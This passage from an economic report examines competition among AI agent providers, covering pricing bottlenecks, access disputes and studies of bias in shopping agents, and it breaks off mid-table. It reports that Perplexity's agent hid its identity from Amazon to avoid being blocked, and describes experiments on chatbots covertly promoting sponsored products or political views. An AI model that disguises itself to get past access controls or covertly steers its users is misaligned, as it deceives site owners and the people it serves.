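Pooled buying power could also benefit users. Agranat and Gal acknowledge that it can offset the power of dominant sellers. They also acknowledge the economist Joseph Harrington's objection that it is awkward to condemn an agent for growing when it grew by serving its users well. But they worry that an agent with few remaining rivals could keep the savings for itself.

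### Data from completed tasks

An agent that books a hotel collects data on which steps worked, where the website's form failed, what the user paid and perhaps whether they cancelled, while a chatbot that recommends a hotel seldom collects data on whether the user booked it. Kapoor and colleagues list such workflow data among the advantages of companies that already have many users. In *Agentic Inequality* (2026), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues warn that the feedback loop between users and data, already familiar from models, could also favour the largest firms' agents.

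As with models, the loop weakens if each new piece of data is worth less than the last, and Agranat and Gal add that some data soon go out of date. But agents may reach diminishing returns late, because they have to use a huge number of rarely visited websites. Suppose an agent needs to see about 20 purchases at a shop before it can use the shop's website reliably, and a small shop receives one in every 100,000 purchases. A provider whose agent has made 10 million purchases would have seen 100 at that shop, while a rival with a million would have seen only 10. The advantage disappears if models become good enough to work out an unfamiliar checkout page as a person would, and they are improving quickly at this.

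Some of the most useful data come from search engines rather than agents. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* calls click and query data, which record what people search for and which results they choose, critical for the contestability of agents. Established search engines have collected such data for decades, so Google's data advantage over a new agent maker here owes little to autonomous execution.

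### Between merchants and their customers

Using several competing providers is called multi-homing, and using only one is single-homing. A merchant that wants to reach everybody has to deal with every agent, while many of its customers may use just one. In 2006 the economist Mark Armstrong called this a "competitive bottleneck". Platforms compete for the users who single-home, but each has a monopoly over access to its own users and can charge merchants a high price for that access.

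Suppose a shoe shop earns 20 on each sale before paying any fee, and 100 of its customers use agent A and no other. If the shop left agent A, 25 of them would still come to it directly, and the agent would sell the other 75 somebody else's shoes. The agent charges the shop a fee f on each sale. The shop earns 100(20 − f) if it stays and 25 × 20 = 500 if it leaves, so the highest fee it will accept is given by

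100(20 − f) = 25 × 20,

and f = 15. At that fee the agent takes 1,500 of the 2,000 that these customers are worth to the shop. The shop pays the fee even on the 25 people who would have come anyway, so the agent captures the full value of the 75 sales it brings.

Autonomous execution raises the maximum fee because fewer customers would go directly to a shop that the provider left out. Someone who uses a search engine looks through the options herself and may notice that her usual shop is missing. If 60 of the 100 customers would then go to the shop's website, the maximum fee is 8. If the agent chooses a pair of shoes and has them delivered, perhaps 10 would notice and go to the website, and the maximum rises to 18.

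Competition for users need not lower the fee. If ten agents of equal size compete, the concentration index is 1,000, far below the American threshold of 1,800. But as long as each customer uses only one agent, that agent is still the main route to her and can still charge the shop up to 15. Competition mostly affects who ends up with the money. The agents spend the fees on attracting users with free subscriptions, cashback or better models, and Armstrong expected platforms to pass on much of their profit in this way. The shop is no better off, and if it raises its prices to cover the fee, its customers pay for these benefits themselves.

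The fee does fall when customers use two agents. Suppose that 50 of the 75 customers whom the shop would otherwise lose also use agent B, and would buy the same shoes there. If both agents charge f, the condition becomes

100(20 − f) = 25 × 20 + 50(20 − f),

and f = 10. If all 75 also use agent B, the same calculation gives a fee of zero, because the shop loses nothing by dropping whichever agent charges more. In practice the fee would fall only to what it costs an agent to handle a sale. Teh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multihoming and Oligopolistic Platform Competition*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. The entry of another platform always lowers the total fees, but whether this shifts the balance in favour of buyers or sellers depends on whether most buyers use one platform or several.

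This requires the customer to turn to agent B when the shop is missing from agent A, not just to have both agents on their phone. A customer who has delegated the whole errand may never learn that the shop was missing.

A shop can also limit the agent's fee by charging less on its own website. If a discount of 4 doubled the number of customers who would come directly, from 25 to 50, the shop would earn 50 × 16 = 800 without the agent, and the maximum fee would fall to 12. Fideres expects dominant agents to forbid such discounts through price-parity clauses, which stop a shop from selling for less elsewhere. These clauses also have a legitimate business reason, since few people would shop through an agent if it cost them more.

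The fee of 15 is a maximum, and real fees could be much lower. Shops have some bargaining power because an agent without popular shops loses users. Belleflamme and Peitz discuss an exception among computer operating systems. The owners of these systems have generally charged developers little or nothing and earned their money from users, even though most people use one system and most developers write for several, which looks like a bottleneck. Belleflamme and Peitz also show that sellers can be better off when they can join both platforms, even though each platform then has a monopoly over its own buyers.

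At present most shops could refuse a high fee. The Autorité de la concurrence found in July 2026 that agents sent French shopping sites less than 5 per cent of their traffic. A shop that lost three quarters of those visits would lose under 4 per cent of its total traffic. The authority expects the agents' share to reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030, when the same three-quarters loss would be 15 to 19 per cent of a shop's total traffic.

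### The case that agents weaken closed platforms

The shoe shop already depends on marketplaces and search engines, and agents might reduce that dependence. Marro and Torr (2026) make the most ambitious version of this argument in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. They argue that services stay closed because connecting them is expensive, large platforms profit from keeping users' data inside, and terms of service often forbid automated access. Agents greatly reduce the expense. If two services store the same contacts in different formats, a model can work out which fields correspond and write the code to convert them. Programmers used to do this by hand and had to redo it whenever either service changed.

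A platform that refuses to offer an API may still be unable to keep agents out, because an agent can use its website as a person would, by reading the page and clicking buttons. Marro and Torr cite results on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The best success rate rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 per cent for humans. They conclude that any two digital services will be able to exchange data, whether or not their owners cooperate. A seller could then have her agent list the same goods on a large marketplace and a small one, and she would lose little by leaving either.

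In the shoe-shop example, agent B could be an existing marketplace. Suppose it charges 12 per sale and that 50 of the 75 customers would buy there if the shop left agent A. The shop would then earn 25 × 20 + 50 × 8 = 900 without agent A, so agent A could charge at most 11. The marketplace would also find it harder to keep its fee at 12 once customers can buy the same shoes through an agent. A shop that now pays a marketplace 12 is better off with an agent that charges 11, even though the agent looks like a gatekeeper.

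Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut the cost of finding prices, negotiating and checking that the other side has kept to the deal. Consumers should gain most where firms now profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone. An agent can also get quotes from dozens of suppliers at almost no extra cost, and can keep negotiating after a person would have tired of it. Sharp and colleagues think cheap agents could also let start-ups do work that would otherwise require hiring many people.

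Lower search costs do not guarantee lower prices, however. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but that it largely did not. When products differ, better search can even raise prices, because a buyer who finds exactly the lamp she wanted is less inclined to settle for a cheaper one. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

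Marro and Torr acknowledge weaknesses in their case. A model can match two fields wrongly and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and website owners are already trying to block agents. Marro and Torr also concede, citing Agranat and Gal, that lock-in may move from the closed platforms to the agents. This last concession is the most damaging because, although they show how an agent could help someone leave a marketplace, the agent could gain power as the marketplace loses it.

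The same technology might also help her leave the agent. Fideres suggests that models could learn to convert a company's workflows and connectors from one provider's format to another's. This seems plausible for anything written down, such as standing instructions. Conversion would help less with tacit knowledge that the old provider never shows her, and she would still have to grant every permission again.

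### Who uses more than one?

The best data on multi-homing concern firms that buy access to models, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to hundreds of models. The share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of those firms put over 90 per cent of their use through a single model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives more than relying on them. An earlier analysis of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that multi-homing was common among apps.

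The firm-level figures come from Azure, which did not yet sell Anthropic's models, so a firm that used two OpenAI models could count as multi-homing. Azure's records would also omit any Claude models a firm bought through Amazon. The figures could therefore overstate or understate multi-homing.

A firm that concentrates its use on one model may still be able to switch. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter's rankings at some point in 2025. Customers who reach models through an API evidently do switch, at least when a marketplace makes it easy. Demirer and colleagues did not study consumer apps, or agents with access to a company's files and accounts.

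The Autorité de la concurrence found that people often use several agents, but that finding also covers chatbots. Oxera (2020) gives general reasons to expect people to use fewer agents at once when the agents act for them. People use several platforms when the services differ, as Netflix and Prime Video do, and tend to use one when joining takes money, time or effort. Chatbots are free and take a minute to join. A second shopping agent needs its own logins, card details and weeks of corrections, and may be no better than the first. People could easily keep asking several chatbots for advice while letting only one agent spend their money.

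The size of the purchase probably matters too. Suppose checking a second agent takes a user five minutes, which she values at $2, and saves her 3 per cent on average. She would save only 90 cents on a $30 order, so she wouldn't bother, but she would check before booking a $2,000 holiday because she would save $60. The bottleneck should therefore be strongest for small, frequent purchases such as groceries, and weakest for large ones such as travel and insurance. Letting users take their memory from one agent to another would weaken it for both by making a second agent easier to set up. For small orders, a service could also check automatically by requesting prices from several agents before each purchase, much as OpenRouter chooses among suppliers of the same model, but only if the agents' providers agreed to respond.

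## How can owners of models, devices and websites shut out rival agents?

A choice of agents helps a user only if each agent can work with her phone, her apps and the shops she buys from. The companies that own these often sell their own agents, and they can deny or degrade a rival's access to an input or to customers. Economists call this foreclosure. Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* distinguishes foreclosure of agents from foreclosure by agents. Foreclosure of an agent happens when another company withholds something the agent needs, such as a model, an operating system or a website. Foreclosure by an agent happens when so many people rely on one agent that its provider can use it against other businesses, for instance by sending every pizza order to a delivery service the provider owns.

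In July 2025 Bostoen and Krämer, whose project had support or input from Meta, Qualcomm and several regulators, considered the shutting out of agents the more immediate danger. The best-documented disputes, over Windsurf, WhatsApp and Amazon, all involve agents being shut out. Shutting out includes cases where a model maker stops supplying another company's agent. The model maker may well sell an agent too, but its power to exclude the other company comes from the model.

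Bostoen and Krämer imagine a user who asks her agent to buy a sweater she has seen on a billboard and have it delivered when she is at home. The agent needs the phone's camera, a shopping app or browser, a means of payment and her calendar. Each may have a different owner, and any owner can block the task or make it so clumsy that she gives up on the agent.

### When refusing access pays

An owner that shuts out a rival gives up whatever profit it made from serving the rival's users. In return, some of those users may switch to the owner's own product. Let m be the profit from serving one of the rival's users, M the profit from one user of the owner's product, and d the share of the rival's users who would switch to it. Refusing access pays if

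d × M > m.

Suppose a model maker earns $5 a month on each user of a rival's coding tool that runs on its model, and $15 on each user of its own coding tool. Cutting off the rival tool then raises its earnings if more than a third of that tool's users switch to its own. Fewer need to switch if some of the others move to tools that also run on its model. If 20 per cent move to the model maker's tool and another 50 per cent move to other tools that buy from it, it earns 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = $5.50 per user of the tool it cut off, up from $5. A model maker can therefore lose little or no money by cutting off one tool, but cutting off all of them at once would risk sending them to a competitor's model.

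This counts only immediate profit. An owner might accept a loss today by refusing an agent access because it fears that the agent will later stand between it and its customers. It might also refuse for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as fraud or a shortage of computing power. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason led to a refusal, because one that protects security may also be profitable.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

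Windsurf made an agent-assisted coding tool that let programmers choose among models, including Claude. In spring 2025, news spread that OpenAI was buying the company for $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May, it did not give Windsurf direct access to them, although rival coding tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar. In early June, Anthropic also cut back Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

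Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity but Anthropic had refused. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf were the main reason for cutting access. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing resources.

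Both reasons are believable. When computing power is scarce, every request that Anthropic serves for Windsurf displaces another customer's, so m is close to zero and refusal costs almost nothing. But the takeover explains why Anthropic turned away Windsurf and kept supplying Cursor, which a shortage alone doesn't. Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code, to sell to the same programmers.

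The damage was limited. A newsletter item, *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, records that Windsurf quickly found other computing suppliers for the older Claude models, though not for Claude 4. Customers could still use Claude 4 with an API key from their own Anthropic account. The OpenAI deal fell through in July 2025. Google then hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's users got the Claude models back about six weeks after losing them.

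Bostoen and Krämer worry about an "open early, closed late" strategy, in which a supplier welcomes developers until they depend on it. The Windsurf case looks more like a reaction to one takeover than such a plan, but it shows how little warning a customer may get. The OECD considers access to models, rather than openness alone, a key determinant of whether firms that build on them can offer something different. The latest open-weight models give such firms better fallbacks than Windsurf had. A government can also cause a cut-off. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic withdrew two of its strongest models in June 2026 after a US order to block foreign nationals from using them.

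### The assistant that comes with the phone

Google lets people install rival assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on Android, its phone operating system. But it has kept many of the functions that turn an assistant into an agent almost entirely for Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Gemini answers to a spoken "Hey Google" even when the screen is off. It can read what is on the screen and offer a flight number when a friend asks for it. Through a function called Computer Control, it can open a shopping list in a hidden window, then open the supermarket's app and order each item while the user does something else. A rival on the same phone can't do any of this, so it looks worse even if its model is better.

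About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to open 11 Android functions to competitors free of charge. They cover ways to start an assistant, information about what the user is doing, actions in other apps, and use of the phone's processor and built-in models. Google has until 1 August 2027 to do most of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for different wake words at once. If Google extends one of these functions for Gemini, it must offer competitors the same extension at the same time.

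Google has a legitimate reason for caution, because an agent that can read every message and press every button exposes users to theft if its maker is careless or dishonest. When the Commission opened the proceedings in January 2026, Google said that Android was already open and that more rules could compromise privacy and security. The Commission partly accepted this. For five of the most sensitive functions, including screen automation, Google may require rivals to pass a privacy and security certification in which independent third parties also take part. Google must publish final terms by May 2027 and accept or reject each applicant within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for returning discretionary control to the gatekeeper. The criticism seems fair, but giving access to any app that calls itself an assistant would be worse. Much will depend on how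 strict Google's terms are.

Even if rival assistants had the same functions, Gemini would keep the advantage of already being on the phone. Few people replace an assistant that works, so placement on a new phone is worth paying for. Under the Commission's decision, phone makers may still choose which assistant to install and set as the default, and may charge for that position.

Microsoft has done much the same by building Copilot into Windows and Office. In January 2025 it added Copilot to its household Office subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. People who have paid for one assistant as part of Word have less reason to pay for another. They also benefit because Copilot already has access to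 their documents and needs no setup.

Default placement gives an assistant a strong advantage but does not guarantee it the most users. ChatGPT became the most widely used assistant although OpenAI had no operating system or office suite, and Copilot has not overtaken it despite being in front of hundreds of millions of office workers. Gemini has grown quickly, but its models caught up with OpenAI's in the same period, and nobody has separated the effect of default placement from the effect of better models.

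### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, where users can reach it from several places. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how this integration first drew the Italian authority's attention. The WhatsApp for Business API lets a company connect its own systems to WhatsApp so that, for example, an airline can answer a passenger's question there. Rival AI companies used it to offer their assistants as contacts. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia and Poke as assistants that people could message on WhatsApp until January.

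On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API from 15 January 2026. Under the new terms, an airline could still run a chatbot that answered questions about its flights, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban there while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and warned Meta in February 2026 that it might step in before the case was over. Meta let the assistants back in for a fee on 4 March 2026, and in May it offered them a month free of charge (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

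Neither offer satisfied the Commission. It gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 9 June 2026). It considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

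A small fee can shut out rival assistants because they send so many messages. If Meta charged 3 cents per reply, a user who received 300 replies a month would cost the assistant's developer $9 a month in fees alone, and most users of AI assistants pay nothing. An airline that answers two questions per passenger would pay only 6 cents for each passenger.

Meta disputes nearly all of this. It told the Commission that AI companies did not need WhatsApp to reach people, that the load on its systems justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all these arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also complained publicly that some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, to the detriment of the European businesses that pay for it.

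That complaint has some merit. OpenAI can afford to pay for the messages it sends, and a price that covered Meta's costs would be hard to object to. But the argument would justify a moderate fee, and Meta first responded with a ban. While access was free, Meta earned nothing from rival assistants' replies, so m was zero or slightly negative, and Meta stood to gain even if only a few users moved to Meta AI. Both the technical load and the wish to promote its own assistant gave Meta a reason to shut rivals out.

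The order runs until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has so far found an infringement only "at first sight", and its full investigation continues. The order does not apply in the United States, where Meta offers Muse in WhatsApp.

### Amazon and Perplexity

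Websites have a different problem with agents. A shop usually wants the sale, whether a person or an agent places the order. But an agent ignores the advertisements and suggestions that a person would see, and if users come to think of the agent as the place where they shop, the shop becomes an interchangeable supplier. Bostoen and Krämer call this the "DoorDash problem", after the American delivery company, because people who ask an agent for a pizza may stop caring which app it orders from.

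Suppose Amazon earns $3 on an order placed by an agent and $5 on one placed by a person, with the extra $2 coming from advertising she sees while browsing. Blocking agents is then profitable if customers place more than 60 per cent of the blocked orders themselves, since 0.6 × $5 = $3. A shop with many loyal customers can expect this, but a small shop whose customers would buy elsewhere can't. Large retailers therefore have the strongest motive to block agents, and Amazon also sells its own agents.

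Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Browsers normally send websites a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent, so Amazon could not easily filter it out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

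Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet agent as a human shopper. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also alleged that the agent made shopping on its site worse and exposed customers' private data, and that Amazon had to filter out automated traffic before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because passwords and order histories do need protection and Amazon would lose money if shoppers never saw its advertisements.

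In March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity's browser, Comet, from Amazon's store, though she had called it a close decision. The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban during the appeal and lifted it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon like any other browser. When the user activates Comet's agent, it takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next. Amazon argued that Perplexity was doing the shopping, because its servers direct each step. The judges disagreed. They thought the user had probably accessed Amazon, with the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

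On 10 September, the appeals court again ruled against Amazon, rejecting its latest request to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had amended its complaint and now accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that conflicted with evidence from its own servers. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

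The August ruling gives agents only limited protection. The judges interpreted an anti-hacking law and ruled only on the facts before them, as Retail Insight Network notes. They did not order Amazon to serve agents, so it can keep blocking any it recognises. The facts may also differ for newer agents such as dots and Muse, which use machines run by OpenAI and Meta. If those machines contact Amazon directly, a court could decide that the agent's provider, not the user, accessed Amazon's systems. Perplexity's victory might then protect agents that run on a user's laptop but not most of those launched in autumn 2026.

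Meta wants Muse to be able to shop where its users shop, but it also wants to decide which assistants those users can message on WhatsApp.

### Two protocols for agents that buy

Shops that do want business from agents need a more reliable way to admit them than having software click through pages made for people. To provide this, two groups of companies have published protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange messages.

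OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. A merchant that uses it to sell through ChatGPT sends OpenAI a regularly updated file of its products, prices and stock. The merchant also sets up server addresses where an agent can open a checkout, change the delivery option, and complete or cancel the order. For payment, the merchant receives a token that stands in for the customer's card and works only for that merchant, up to a set amount. The merchant can still decline the order and remains the legal seller, responsible for delivery and returns.

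Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026, after developing it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Under the protocol, a merchant publishes a profile at a fixed address on its own website. The profile lists what an agent can do there, such as check out, link a loyalty account or follow an order, and which payment methods the shop takes. An agent reads the profile and uses the functions that both it and the merchant support. A shop that wants to sell inside Google's search engine or the Gemini app must also list its products in Merchant Center, Google's catalogue service.

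Both specifications are open, so anyone may copy and use them for free. At launch, OpenAI and Stripe maintained theirs together, while Google ran its protocol with its retail partners and had more than 20 other backers, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. OpenAI began with Etsy's American sellers and planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants. Endorsements are easy to give, however, and are a poor guide to how many purchases go through a protocol. In July 2026, agents in France still left payment to merchants' own sites. Etsy, Shopify and Stripe support both protocols, so neither looks likely to displace the other soon.

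A common protocol could greatly help small agents. Bostoen and Krämer warn that if businesses have to adapt their services to each agent separately, they will adapt them only to the biggest agents. Suppose a shop earns $20 on a sale and supporting one more agent costs it $10,000 a year. The shop will support an agent that brings 2,000 extra sales a year, worth $40,000, but not one that brings 100, worth $2,000. If both agents use the same protocol, the shop pays the $10,000 only once and can support the small agent at almost no additional cost.

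The benefit shrinks if the company behind the protocol keeps control of other decisions. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is easy to copy, but a start-up that does so still lacks ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI decides which merchants may sell to them. OpenAI also said at launch that when several merchants offer the same product, ChatGPT considers whether each has enabled ChatGPT's checkout, along with price, availability and quality. A shop may therefore adopt the protocol to protect its ranking. Whoever writes the next version of the protocol can also favour its own payment or login service, or add a function to its own agent months before others learn how it works.

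Android is a precedent for this. Its core code is open source and free for any phone maker to use, yet Google kept the "Hey Google" command and Computer Control for its own assistant. Merchants who object to a change in a commerce protocol could in theory keep using the old version, but they would only do so if the big agents did too.

### How far competition has suffered

The cases show that owners can shut out rival agents and sometimes do. A model supplier and the owners of an operating system, a messaging app and a shop have each shut out rivals or limited what they could do. Meta and Anthropic acted while they had competing products to sell. Changing the terms of access took them days or weeks. The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta's announcement, which is quick for a competition authority.

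There is much less evidence that competition has suffered. Comet kept working on Amazon during most of the lawsuit. Windsurf lost its independence, but largely because its leaders left for Google, and programmers had several other tools. The Commission based its WhatsApp order on the risk of serious harm, not on measured losses. ChatGPT, with its billion monthly users, did not need WhatsApp. Luzia and Poke probably needed it far more, and a start-up that abandoned its plans after reading Meta's new terms would not appear in any statistics.

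Comparing Italy with Spain or Germany may show how much the ban mattered. If rival assistants stayed on WhatsApp in Italy but disappeared from it in the other countries in January, researchers could compare how many users each assistant gained in each country over the following weeks. A small difference would support Meta's claim that its competitors could do without WhatsApp.

Google's restrictions on Android probably matter more for competition than any of the others. They affect well over half of European phone users, cover the functions that separate an agent from a chatbot, and may remain in place until August 2027. By then many people will have let Gemini learn their habits and given it their passwords, so even a rival with equal access to the phone will have to persuade them to start again.

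## How far can agent makers steer what people buy and read?

Even an agent with full access to phones and shops has to choose what to show its user. It may favour a hotel because of an accident of training, because the hotel paid, or because its maker gains from the choice. It may favour certain news or political arguments for the same reasons. Experiments have found plenty of accidental favouritism in shopping agents. In experiments, a chatbot instructed to promote certain products also did so very effectively, but an eight-week trial of covert political persuasion found only a tiny effect.

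### Biases without a motive

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test what shopping agents respond to. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models picked it. Claude picked a product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini tended to favour the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list, which is closer to what an agent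 receives through a commerce protocol.

The models' preference for products in the middle of the top row is almost certainly an accident, because it is hard to see who would want it. The models were also less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", which is the opposite of what a company that sells advertising would aim for. If they would otherwise choose a product 10 per cent of the time, they chose it between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent of the time when it had the label. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

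Preferences for particular websites have clearer winners and losers. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results that met the same requirements and held the same position in the list. Ten models favoured Booking.com, while half of the 12 avoided Expedia, which sells much the same thing.

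These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues studied pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where a model chose just one of the two. If the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. Such an agent could send a traveller with a bad knee to a hotel without a lift because of which site listed it. Models chose the same item more often when the researchers put a favoured site's name on it, so the name itself affects the choice. Filling in missing details about the items weakened the preference, which suggests that models use a site's name partly as a substitute for information they don't have.

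New brands may find it particularly hard to get noticed. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models a choice between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. The models never recommended an invented brand. A cautious human shopper might do the same, since an unknown face cream carries some risk.

Models' recommendations depend on more than a brand's fame, however. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 product categories. The models typically said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then a single pick. In 26 of the 42 categories, the usual pick differed from the brand usually named.

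Parikh also found one case of models strongly favouring their maker. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. Yet Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. This suggests that AI companies are not deliberately training their models to promote their own products, since Google would hardly have left out its search engine. But answers alone cannot show what a company intended, which would take evidence such as its instructions to the model, its training data or its internal messages.

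### What ChatGPT and Gemini consult

The Autorité de la concurrence tried to trace shopping advice back to its sources. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it put 350 questions from imaginary buyers to ChatGPT and Gemini, with web search switched on. It asked 100 each about electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 about hotels. For electronics and appliances, it then asked 200 follow-up questions asking for actual offers with prices from French retailers. The authority generated the questions automatically and checked them by hand.

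ChatGPT consulted Reddit, the discussion site, for 87.4 per cent of the opening questions but cited it in only 1.0 per cent of its answers, by the authority's count. (There were two citations, which is 0.6 per cent of 350; the authority seems to have divided by 200.) In the follow-ups, ChatGPT consulted Reddit 171 times and never cited it, while it consulted the retailer Darty 68 times and cited it 52 times. Buyers could learn from the citations where to get a product, but little about where the recommendation might have come from. ChatGPT may have discarded much of what it read on Reddit, however, so these counts don't prove that Reddit influenced its answers.

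Gemini relied on different sites. For opening questions it used YouTube most often, at 19.4 per cent, against 8.6 per cent for ChatGPT. For prices it used the comparison site Idealo in 87 per cent of the follow-ups. Google owns YouTube, so Gemini's use of it could be self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Another possible explanation is that YouTube has a lot of product reviews and Google's systems are good at finding them. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which brought in more English-language sources and probably drew some attention away from French reviewers.

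The authority says these results are illustrative and have no statistical significance. It reached both agents through their APIs, which may not behave like the apps people use. For instance, Gemini's website seems to draw on more of Google's own services. The test covered a single fortnight, and the authority expects it to become outdated once agents get product lists directly from shops instead of searching the web. The test cannot show whether either agent gave bad advice, because the authority recorded sources, not the quality of the recommendations. It has published its data and code so that others can improve on the test.

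### One model behind many agents

If a model is biased against a brand, the bias can appear in every agent that runs on that model, and so affect far more customers than a shop assistant who dislikes the brand. Nearly all the widely used agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Suppose ten agents each serve a tenth of all travellers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a certain hotel. If the agents run on ten unrelated models, three of them will overlook the hotel on average, and the chance that all ten do is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten run on one model and their makers do nothing to change its preferences, that chance rises to 30 per cent. A shared model also makes checking a second agent less useful to the traveller, because the chance that both overlook the hotel is 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for unrelated models.

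Choosing agents from two different companies may not solve this, because their models often make similar choices. Of the 12 sites that Song and colleagues examined most closely, only two were favoured by some models and avoided by another. The 102 models Parikh studied also tended to favour the same brands.

Parikh traces part of this agreement to preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better. In three sets of openly documented models, this stage moved choices 11 to 24 percentage points towards the shared favourites, although the training data mentioned hardly any brands. Often another model selects the better answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this for Tulu 3, an open model, and the stage moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. One company's model may therefore influence which brands other organisations' models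 recommend. Parikh suspects that this happens widely but has not shown it.

The similarity has limits. Agent makers add their own search tools, memory and instructions, and ChatGPT and Gemini read quite different sites in the French test. In the mock shop, Claude bought a particular Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Preferences can also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller that had changed nothing could lose a large share of its agent-driven sales this way, even if nobody at Google had considered the effect.

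### When the seller pays

The best evidence on deliberate commercial steering comes from an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and randomly designated one book in five as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

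| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
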